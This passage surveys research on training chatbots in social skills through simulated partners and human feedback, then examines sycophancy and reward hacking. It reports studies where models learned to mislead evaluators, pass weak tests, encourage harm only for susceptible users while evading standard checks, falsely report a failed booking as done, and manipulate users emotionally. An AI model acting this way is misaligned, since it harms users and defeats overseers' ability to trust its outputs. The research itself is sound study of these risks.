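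### Judging each turn with hindsight

Researchers now use language models to play both sides of much more varied conversations. SOTOPIA is a collection of simulated social situations in which two characters have private goals, such as persuading a friend to share a blanket on a cold camping trip. A language model then scores how well each character did.

*SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used the judged-contribution method from the furniture example. GPT-4o read finished conversations and rated how much each message had contributed to the character's goal, and the researchers multiplied that rating by the final score. They also had GPT-4o rate each message for its effect on the relationship and for what the character learned from the other person, then averaged the three rewards.

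Because no one knows during live training how a conversation will end, the researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings from the conversation so far. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model with 7 billion weights, to imitate GPT-4o's conversations, then used reinforcement learning to improve it one message at a time.

With GPT-4o as its partner, the trained model scored 7.17 out of 10 for reaching its goals in 14 hard situations and 8.31 across all 90. GPT-4o scored 6.97 and 8.19 in the same role. The hard-situation result is impressive for a small model, though a model using another method, AMPO, reached 7.50 by reasoning at length before each message. Across all 90 situations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (8.42) and a model trained with a rival method (8.41) scored slightly higher.

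Yu and colleagues also tested several ways to assign credit. They used a different partner in these tests, so the scores aren't comparable with the 7.17. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 6.76 on the hard situations.

| How each message earned its reward | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Every message gets the final score | 5.61 |
| One chosen message gets the whole score | 6.64 |
| The messages divide the score between them | 6.74 |
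| The judge rates each message separately | 7.21 |
| The same, with relationship and knowledge added | 7.81 |

Giving every message the final score made the model worse than it was before this training. The final model also scored only 6.69 when GPT-4o had to rate each message without seeing the rest of the conversation. A judge that sees an apology before the customer has answered has to guess whether it will help.

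A model trained on one message at a time still gets no practice at following a plan over several turns. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) trained on complete conversations, using a value network to pass credit back from later turns to earlier ones. After each message, a reward model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six qualities, including progress towards the goal, attention to the relationship and coherence. Each quality's score is the share of its criteria that the message meets.

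In the scores for individual turns, rapport and staying in character count more at the start of the conversation, progress towards the goal in the middle, and a good ending for both sides at the close. These scores have a weight of 0.3, while the final result has a weight of 1.

In one simulated conversation, a character called Ethan has to get his friend Benjamin to play a board game faster without offending him. Before training, the model playing Ethan agreed politely with everything, and Benjamin had to propose a time limit himself. After training, the model suggested a timer, accepted Benjamin's offer of ninety seconds a turn, and later held him to it. The judge's goal score rose from 0 to 1, and its relationship score stayed the same.

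Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 9.2 percentage points in goal achievement across four benchmarks and four trained models. This average combines two different measures. On two benchmarks, the share of goals achieved rose by 10.7 and 9.6 percentage points. On the other two, scores rose by 0.93 and 0.71 points on a ten-point scale, and the researchers multiplied these gains by ten before averaging.

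Weak models gained the most from the training. On the benchmark with the largest average gain, a Google model with 4 billion parameters improved from 30.5% to 52.3%, while a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters improved from 50.8% to 54.7%. The best of the trained models reached 59.6%, below the 69.0% that GPT-5.5 reached without this training. For a developer who can afford the stronger model, switching to it may help more than training a weaker one.

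### Rewarding a change in the listener

In persuasion, a simulated listener can report its agreement after every turn, which is a more natural reward than a judge's opinion. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) used these reports to train persuader models with only 3 billion weights. They asked the listener about both the claim and its opposite, because language models sometimes agree with both, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1.

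The reward is the fraction of the remaining distance to full agreement that the listener moved. A change from 0.5 to 0.625 covers a quarter of that distance, so the reward is 0.25. An equal change from 0.75 to 0.875 covers half of it, so the reward is 0.5.

ToMAP is named after theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes. Before arguing, the persuader lists three objections the listener might have, and a separate classifier estimates how strongly the listener holds each one. If the claim is that a city should ban cars from its centre, the listener might care much more about deliveries than parking, so the persuader should address deliveries.

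Han and colleagues report that their Qwen-based persuader was 39.4% more effective than GPT-4o on average across three listeners, but the results varied widely between listeners. The table gives the average change in agreement, in percentage points, after three messages from each side.

| Simulated listener | Untrained small model | Trained without the objections | ToMAP | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
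| Qwen2.5 (used in training) | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 3.3 |
| Phi-4 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 24.2 |

ToMAP was almost twice as effective as GPT-4o with the listener it had practised on. With Phi-4 as the listener, it was hardly better than the untrained model and worse than GPT-4o. The persuader trained without the objections did worse than the untrained model. A second ToMAP persuader, built on a Llama model, transferred better. But the listeners evidently respond to different things, and a persuader can learn what works on one without becoming more persuasive in general.

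In October 2026, Liu and colleagues described a way to read a simulated listener's beliefs without having it write an answer. Each listener has a hidden reason to resist persuasion, such as a firm belief, mixed feelings, a threat to its identity or a dislike of pressure. After every exchange, the researchers copy the conversation and ask the copy three yes-or-no questions: roughly, whether the persuader understands the listener's worries, whether the persuader is convincing, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal. They record the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no", then discard the copy so that the questions don't affect the conversation.

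The belief score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", averaged over the three questions. The reward for a turn is half the change in that score. If the average probabilities are 30% for yes and 70% for no before a message, the score is −0.4. If they are 60% and 40% afterwards, the score is +0.2 and the reward is 0.3. The rewards over a conversation add up to half the total change in the score, so the persuader can't increase its total reward just by prolonging the conversation.

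A persuader could still collect these rewards without ever asking for a decision, so the listener's final decision also counts. The persuader gets 3 points for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for a refusal, plus or minus up to 2 for a judge's view of its strategy. The weight on the belief rewards turned out to matter a great deal:

| Weight on changes in belief | Full acceptance in 120 test scenarios |
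|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 30.0% |

With a weight of 1, the persuader made listeners about as favourable as the best version did, but won full acceptance much less often. The best version's advantage came from getting undecided listeners to decide rather than from avoiding refusals. Compared with the version trained without belief rewards, it cut the share of conversations with no decision from 39.2% to 17.5%, while 9.2% of its listeners still refused.

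Without being told to, the trained persuader asked an open question about the listener's concerns in about 80% of its first messages, then moved on to practical plans and requests for a decision. Good salespeople often do the same, so training with the simulator can produce sensible behaviour. But acceptance varied from 45% to 75% depending on which model played the listener.

### Practising comfort on a simulated user

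Emotional support seems harder to simulate, because the result is a feeling. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Tencent, uses a simulator that gives each imaginary user a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply from the chatbot, the simulator reasons about how this user would feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and writes the user's next message. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward for the whole conversation.

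Qwen2.5-7B, the same small model as in the SOTOPIA work, scored 13.3 before training and 79.2 after it, close to GPT-4o's 79.9. The share of conversations that ended with the simulated user in a very bad mood, below 10 points, fell from 76% to 9%. The best result came from a version that had to write out its thoughts before each reply. Without that step, training raised the score only to 61.7, and models tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you".

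Wang and colleagues call the rewards verifiable because the simulator produces each one through stated reasoning steps. A reader can follow those steps, but nobody can check the score against a person's actual mood. The simulator's ratings reportedly correlate strongly with an established questionnaire about relationships, which makes them more credible as judgements of empathy, but they are still a language model's guess about how someone would feel.

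DeepSeek-V3 played the simulated user in both training and the main test, so the model was tested on the same simulator it had been trained to satisfy. In everyday conversation outside emotional support, with the same kind of simulator, the model's score rose from 37.8 to 62.1, while GPT-4o scored 80.9. Some of the skill carried over, but the small model no longer matched GPT-4o.

A simulated user also reacts more openly than many real people would, because its emotion score falls immediately after a hurtful reply. The researchers found that moderately demanding simulated users could train a better model than more difficult ones. A model that fails with nearly every user may have few successes to learn from.

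### Training from written principles

A developer can also have a model judge replies against a written description of how it should behave, without a simulated partner. Anthropic introduced this approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022), mainly to make its models less harmful. A model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. Anthropic fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. That model then produced pairs of replies, and an AI judge chose the one that better fitted a principle. Anthropic used the judge's choices to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, as developers use raters' choices in RLHF. Human raters still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

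*Claude's Character* (2024) describes how Anthropic used a variant of the method to give its Claude models traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Claude writes user messages relevant to a trait, produces several replies to each, and ranks the replies by how well they fit the character. Suppose the trait is being warm without claiming to know what it can't, and the message is "My sister hasn't answered my texts. She must hate me." The reply "I'm sure she loves you" is warm but claims too much. "That silence sounds painful. Has she gone quiet like this before?" is warm and doesn't claim to know how the sister feels, so it should rank higher.

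Maiya, Bartsch, Lambert and Hubinger (2025) published an open version of the method in *Open Character Training*. They trained three openly available models to adopt 11 different characters, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones. These characters held up better than those set by written instructions when someone tried to talk the model out of them, and the training caused little or no loss of general ability. The method teaches whatever the description contains, so it can produce harmful characters as well as caring ones.

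People remain involved even when no rater compares the replies. They write the principles, and at Anthropic researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour. The judge's standard for warmth also comes from human writing and, in most cases, from earlier training on human ratings, so it may reproduce the raters' biases. One advantage over ratings is that anyone can read the principles and object to them. But the judge only compares a reply with a description, so a chatbot could fit the description of a caring friend without making anyone feel better.

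### Do people agree with the AI judges?

People checked the AI judges' work for several of these systems. Yu and colleagues asked human judges to score how well three models achieved their goals on the same ten-point scale that GPT-4o used.

| Training method | GPT-4o's score | Human judges' score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method (SOTOPIA-π) | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reward for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
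| SOTOPIA-RL, with all three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Human raters and GPT-4o ranked the models in the same order, but the improvement over the earlier method was 0.48 points in the human ratings, about half the 0.97 points in GPT-4o's. Most of the difference comes from the rewards for relationships and knowledge, which raised GPT-4o's score by 0.60 and the human score by 0.09. Since GPT-4o also provided the ratings used in training, the model may have partly learned to produce what GPT-4o rates highly. Yu and colleagues argue against this because the gains held with five different judge models and five different partners, but those were all language models and could share the same preferences.

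For SocialRL, people's ratings of 100 conversations correlated with the automatic scores at 0.93 for goals and 0.95 for relationships. The correlation was 0.82 for individual turns, which are harder to judge. For ToMAP, Han and colleagues had people read 100 conversations and infer the simulated listener's opinion on a five-point scale. Their answers matched the listener's own report 78% of the time.

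These results are encouraging for AI judges, but they don't test the simulated partners. A judge can correctly report that a simulated listener was convinced, even if no real person would have been. *Deal or No Deal?* calculated its scores by simple arithmetic, which left no room for judging error, but much of the improvement still disappeared when the programs negotiated with people.

### How closely do simulated people resemble real ones?

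*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares simulated listeners with people who reported their beliefs after every message from GPT-5. In one analysis, 44 of 84 people barely changed their beliefs. The other 40 changed theirs substantially near the start, then partly reverted. A simulated listener that moves steadily towards agreement would therefore misrepresent when persuasion happens, even if its final belief matched the human average.

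The researchers also tested simulated listeners with a deliberately bad persuader, which only repeated that the claim was true or false. Two of the listeners, both prompted language models, changed their opinions more for this persuader than for GPT-5, by about 8 and 10 points on a 100-point scale. When asked whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, one went from about 3% agreement to 92% after four repetitions, but hardly changed its answer when GPT-5 argued. Few people would change their minds so completely in response to repetition, though the study did not test this with people because GPT-5 was the persuader in all its human conversations.

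This is a serious problem for training, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward. The 2017 negotiators learned to repeat their demands, and the persuader that Han and colleagues trained without the list of objections also became more repetitive during training. Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this by instructing their simulated listeners to become permanently resistant to any strategy used more than twice without progress. That rule discourages repetition, but a persuader may learn other ways to exploit the reward that the instructions don't cover.

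The choice of listener also changed which persuader ranked highest. Among six persuaders, including several of 2026's leading models, the one that only repeated itself came first with one listener, second with another, and last with a third designed to behave more like a person. This third listener stores probabilities for several related beliefs and adjusts them in response to each argument. For example, the probability it assigns to "social media makes people stupid" might depend partly on the probability it assigns to "short videos reduce attention".

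GPT-5.4 rated conversations with this more structured listener 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for an ordinary simulated listener. But those ratings came from a language model, and the evidence from people's own reports is weaker. When the simulated listeners started with the same beliefs as real participants, the structured one predicted a person's beliefs with an average error of 0.143, compared with 0.145 for the ordinary ones. The researchers call their findings provisional.

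### Which gains survived contact with people?

Of the programs trained with simulated partners in this section, only those in *Deal or No Deal?* have published results with human partners that allow a direct comparison. Against people, planning with rollouts kept some of its advantage over imitation, averaging 5.2 points to imitation's 4.7, but reinforcement learning lost its advantage. The main gains reported for SOTOPIA-RL, SocialRL, ToMAP, RLVER and the belief-based rewards all come from conversations with language models, and Liu and colleagues say it is still unknown whether their gains carry over to people.

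These newer systems may do better than the 2017 result suggests. The simulated partner in that study was a small network trained on a few thousand short negotiations, while current language models have learned from far more human conversation and can play many characters. They also start with a much better command of language, so they have less to gain from crude tactics. However, longer training gives a model more chances to learn its partner's quirks.

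Testing a finished model with people costs much less than training it on them. Belief-based rewards raised acceptance among simulated listeners from 35.8% to 52.5%. If they raised it as much among people, a randomised experiment with about 135 people per version would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the gain were half as large, the experiment would need about 540 people per version, still far fewer than took part in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments.

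## Does feedback teach skill, or only how to please the judge?

The main objection to the idea that feedback teaches interpersonal skill is that a training algorithm works only with the score it receives. If a rater, a user or a reward model gives the same score to a reply that helped the person and one that only seemed to, training strengthens both equally. Even if many well-rated replies do help, a model may also learn to produce ones that only look helpful.

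*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards: what the developer wants, the judgement a person makes, and the automatic score that stands in for that judgement during training. People can often see the fault when the automatic score differs from human judgement, as with the misplaced farewells that Meta's assistant learned from heart reactions. A fault is harder to catch when human judgement differs from what the developer wants, because the model has misled the people checking it.

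### An outcome that training did not reward

To tell whether feedback has taught a chatbot skill or only how to please the judge, developers need to measure an outcome that wasn't used in training. Suppose a chatbot trained on tenants' ratings helps them write to their landlords about broken heating, and its average rating rises from 4.1 to 4.5 out of 5. If the share of landlords who fix the heating also rises, from 40% to 55%, the ratings taught the chatbot something useful, but if the share stays at 40%, the chatbot has only become better at pleasing tenants. The outcome measure must not share the weaknesses of the training feedback, so an AI grader that gives high scores to the same phrases as the reward model would be a poor check.

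Persuasion comes closest to passing this test. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict changes in people's reported beliefs, and the replies it chose changed what new participants reported believing. Lasting beliefs or later actions would be independent outcomes, but the researchers measured neither for those replies.

The evidence that feedback teaches rapport is mixed. Most new versions of Meta's characters appealed to both the paid raters and the public, but the public's response was measured by use, which is another form of approval. In a month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, warmer models did no better than distant ones on emotional health, an outcome independent of approval.

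Emotional support has the weakest evidence, because the simulator that rewarded Tencent's small model also supplied its main test score.

### What raters prefer

Factual questions allow a cleaner test because researchers can check the answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all now superseded. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised an argument or poem more if the user said they liked it.

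To see whether human feedback could be responsible, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used GPT-4 to describe how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model predicted from these features which reply the worker had chosen, and was right 71% of the time. Agreement with the user was one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The workers also favoured truthful replies.

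In a further experiment with 266 common misconceptions, Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 scored a well-written reply endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the false reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the false reply scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also preferred the explained corrections overall, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These raters did not necessarily hold the misconceptions, and someone who does may find the correction less welcome.

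Training on these preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but using Claude 2's reward model to choose another model's replies reduced two kinds. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute too.

### More convincing but no more correct

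Wen and colleagues measured approval and correctness separately, before and after RLHF. In one task, a model with 7 billion weights read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote a program. The researchers then gave people three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes for each program, and paid them more for correct judgements.

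| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Incorrect work that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

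Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Guessing between two possible answers would be wrong half the time, so the first model's arguments left people worse off than guessing. The trained models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed the simple checks people usually make.

These models did acquire an interpersonal skill as defined here, since they became better at changing what people believed. But the developer had wanted correct answers and got persuasion instead, which shows that feedback can teach a skill nobody asked for. The same could happen in emotional support, where a model might learn to convince people that it has helped them.

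### Singling out susceptible users

A model that knows something about its user can please different people in different ways. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested where this could lead by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from simulated users. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from single replies marked good or bad and doesn't need paired comparisons. They repeated the training in rounds, each time using reactions to the newest model's conversations.

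In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. The researchers made some users gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. These users rewarded encouragement, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while giving appropriate advice to everyone else.

Training on user approval can reward a model for giving harmful encouragement to a small group of susceptible users. Suppose most users give good advice a thumbs-up 80% of the time and harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while for the susceptible 2% the figures are 30% and 90%. Giving everyone good advice gets an average approval of 79.0%, and giving everyone harmful encouragement gets 11.6%. A model that gives harmful encouragement only to the susceptible users, and good advice to the rest, gets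 80.2%. That is only 1.2 percentage points better than good advice for everyone, but it triples approval among susceptible users, and the other users' ratings don't discourage it because those users never see it.

A developer looking at the average would also miss the harm. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour.

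The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often those results occur in products. Language models played the users, and the researchers decided what those users would reward. In another setting, users who chose a harmful action always had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

### Warmth can reduce accuracy without a judge

Sycophancy can also arise from copying examples. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote replies from real chatbot conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models, including GPT-4o, to copy the warmer replies. The training set had only 3,667 pairs of messages, according to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be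 warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025).

The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. On questions with nothing added, errors rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with a rise of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general trivia. The published summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

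Fine-tuning in general did not cause the warm models' extra errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 lower than before. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on most tests of general ability. They kept their knowledge but used it less reliably when answering people.

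This training used no raters or reward model. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest the cause is human writing, where warmth often goes together with avoiding contradiction. A developer who stopped using ratings would therefore still need to check whether a comforting model had become less truthful. Someone frightened about a symptom needs both comfort and the right medical advice.

### Advice that people like too much

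In personal conflicts, advice that pleases one person can harm another. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When a Reddit community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

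The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In the first two, people imagined being in a conflict where others had judged them to be at fault, and they read either a sycophantic reply or one that disagreed with them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two models over eight turns.

| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
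|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's style | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed author | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +25% | −10% |

In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people trusted sycophantic replies more, rated them as higher quality and were more inclined to use the model again. Developers collect these reactions, so training on them would favour the replies that made people less willing to apologise. Neither a friendlier style nor telling people that the reply came from an AI system changed the effect on the relationship. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may be part of the cause.

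These experiments measured what people intended to do, and people often don't act on good intentions. Being less willing to apologise is also not always bad. In the live chats, some participants may have been right not to apologise, and encouraging someone in an abusive relationship to reconcile could be dangerous. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm, because other people had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

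### Do people reward an accurate assistant?

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. They told one to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions. All four answered 53% to 54% of neutral knowledge questions correctly, but they differed greatly when a simulated user kept disputing their answers.

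The researchers then recruited 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of the versions and another 198 to get feedback on emails they had written. An AI grader scored the emails without being shown which version had given the feedback.

| Version | Accuracy after repeated challenges | Discussions in which the person's confidence fell | Improvement in the email, on a scale of 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
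| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 13.9% | +0.34 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 3.6% | +0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 7.0% | +0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 9.7% | +0.24 |

People in the policy discussions rated the accuracy-first version lowest for respect, at 3.66 out of 5 compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. They were also less satisfied with it than with any other version. Yet the final emails did not detectably differ in quality. A developer who chose among the versions by these ratings would reject the most accurate one without measurably improving people's writing.

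People did not rate the two sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one already agreed with them so often. Flattery beyond a certain point may therefore earn little extra approval. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the accuracy-first version expressed it. If the problem was tone, a model could learn to disagree more gracefully. The ratings and the emails also came from different people doing different tasks, so the study doesn't show that anyone preferred an assistant that had helped them less.

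### Sycophancy in models from 2026

A model that agrees with a correct statement isn't being sycophantic, so counting all agreement overstates sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted only inappropriate agreement, where a reply endorses or fails to challenge something that needs correction. They wrote 3,298 messages to invite such agreement and tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. An AI grader judged the replies and matched human judgements about 92% of the time.

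The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Some models almost never showed sycophancy on this test, so current training evidently doesn't make it inevitable. But the messages were artificial and deliberately difficult, so these percentages don't measure how often the models flatter people in ordinary use.

The models were more likely to agree inappropriately with the users who most needed a challenge, those who seemed closed to disagreement. They did so for 34.2% of these users' messages, compared with 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to disagreement.

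When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The notes a companion AI stores about a user may therefore indicate what that user would like to hear.

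### Approval often tracks real help

People usually have good reasons for liking a response, which is the best reply to the objection that feedback only teaches a system to please the judge. A person who asks for help with a eulogy for her brother can tell whether the draft sounds like him, so her rating contains information that no outside grader has.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this idea on three collections of human comparisons: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, votes by users of the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, the five-country collection described earlier. For each type of claim, the table shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

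| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right, which weakens the view that raters simply enjoy flattery. But in Chatbot Arena, the largest gap is in the last row, where agreement is most harmful. A chatbot with interpersonal skill should be able to handle the messages in that row, such as a man's claim that he was entitled to read his partner's diary.

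A model can learn the wrong rule even when the approval it receives is well-founded. If users are right in most of the training conversations, the model can earn high scores by learning "agree with the user" instead of the harder rule "agree when the user is right". Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest balancing the data to include enough cases where the user needs correction. They examined the existing comparisons but did not train models on a rebalanced set, so the remedy is still untested.

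### Better judges

Developers can also try to improve the judges. Community Alignment shows a small preference for agreement, which suggests that the choice of raters and instructions matters, though it also differs from the other collections in its conversations and replies. Wen and colleagues selected experienced evaluators, trained them on examples and paid them more for correct judgements, but the models still misled them. More time should help, since groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the reference answers for the reading task. Sharma and colleagues recommend combining several people's judgements or giving raters assistance, but they did not test assisted raters.

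*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* tested a change to the reward model. Before it scored a reply, a short exchange was added to the conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The replies it then chose were less sycophantic than the ordinary reward model's choices. When a model that had been told to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model picked a false reply about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have done so about 25% of the time, because in those cases none of the candidates corrected the user.

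When an AI judge replaces the human rater, its instructions can still reward the wrong behaviour, even if they sound kind. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and had Claude Opus write scoring rules for them. The rule for supportiveness rewarded replies to users that "validate their views". After training on such rules, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% after training on rules that favoured the opposite values. The effect was modest, and 20 randomly chosen values produced differences in both directions.

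### Later outcomes and several signals

Rewarding later outcomes would address the problem most directly. A developer could ask people a month later whether they had repaired a friendship, and train on the answers. There is little direct evidence that this works, partly because such feedback is slow and noisy. Suppose distress scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. If one version of a chatbot lowers distress by 1 point more than another immediately after a conversation, a randomised comparison needs about 63 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 0.2 points remain after a month, the same chance requires about 1,570 people per version.

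Rewarding a model for longer-term results could also make manipulation more effective. Williams and colleagues expect this to happen as training methods for long conversations improve, because a model could then learn to influence people gradually. In their early experiments, training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than training on one or two turns. A delayed reward is safer if it measures a benefit outside the conversation, such as a repaired friendship, than if it measures whether the person still likes the chatbot.

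Developers can also combine several signals, so that approval is only part of the score. OpenAI was already doing this when its GPT-4o update failed, which shows that the weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. In one of two versions they tried, Williams and colleagues mixed in data from human judgements of helpfulness and safety. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the training data, it was not particularly effective at stopping the harmful behaviour, although the models scored better on standard safety tests.

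In the second, GPT-4o-mini removed conversations with harmful replies before training. This often helped, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. One simulated chatbot was supposed to book travel with a tool that always failed. Without the filter, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but was still rewarded for avoiding complaints, so it learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

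### Social reward hacking

All these remedies assume that people's wishes stay the same while the system learns to meet them. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) argues instead that a relationship with an AI system shapes both what a person wants and how they judge what they get, so the target of training changes as the relationship develops.

Training on human feedback creates a risk of social reward hacking, in which a system raises its score by using the relationship to change the person. Unlike ordinary sycophancy, which fits a reply to views the user already holds, social reward hacking could give the user new wants that the system then satisfies. For example, an AI companion might answer every goodbye by saying how lonely it will be. The user starts to feel guilty about leaving, stays longer each night, and eventually rates the companion highly because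 it seems to need them.

Asking users whether they are happy with an AI companion would not show whether it is good for them, because the relationship may have shaped their answer. Researchers could test this better by asking people beforehand what they hope to gain, checking later whether they got it, and measuring their sleep, work and time with friends. In an experiment by Kirk and colleagues, some participants came to want the conversations more while liking the model less, which is consistent with this concern. But the researchers set the model's warmth themselves, so the result doesn't show that training on feedback produces this pattern.

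Attachment can also be good for people. They become attached to friends, therapists and pets, and these relationships are comforting partly because they continue. If a widower talks to a chatbot every evening, the habit might give him the confidence to join a walking group, or it might replace his weekly call to his daughter. His ratings and hours of use could be identical in both cases. A rule that treated his attachment as harm would take away a source of comfort in the first case, while a rule that rewarded it would make the second worse.

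For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations, surveyed over 4,000 users and ran a 28-day randomised trial with close to 1,000 people. The effect of voice conversations on wellbeing depended on factors such as how people felt at the start and how long they used ChatGPT in total. The link with time is hard to interpret, because people who feel worse may also talk for longer.

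A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional signs in the conversations. An average across all users could look harmless even if some of these people were becoming isolated, just as the average obscured the 2% in the simulated experiment. It could also obscure people whom the chatbot helped. To find out which is happening, a developer needs to recruit enough heavy users to study them separately, and ask about their lives outside the chat.

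## How does learning from feedback differ from reading or watching?

Training a chatbot only on recordings of people who converse well would remove its incentive to flatter raters, but it would introduce other problems. The table compares learning from recordings alone with learning from feedback alone.

| | Reading or watching | Feedback on the chatbot's own conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conversations does it learn from? | Other people's | Its own, with users, trainers or raters |
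| What counts as success? | Predicting what the person said or did next | A high rating, a return visit or a measured result, such as a changed belief |
| Does anyone correct its mistakes? | No, because nobody in a recording responds to them | Yes, if someone judges or rewrites the replies that went wrong |
| Can it tell cause from correlation? | Rarely, because speakers had reasons for their words that the recording may leave out | Sometimes, if the developer tries different replies in similar situations |

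Most real training falls between the two columns. Developers can use raters' comparisons of replies that other models wrote, which is feedback on someone else's conversations. They can also add a measure of success to recordings by keeping only the conversations that ended well. Hackenburg and colleagues tried this filtering for persuasion in 2025, and it worked less well than their reward model.

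### How small mistakes add up

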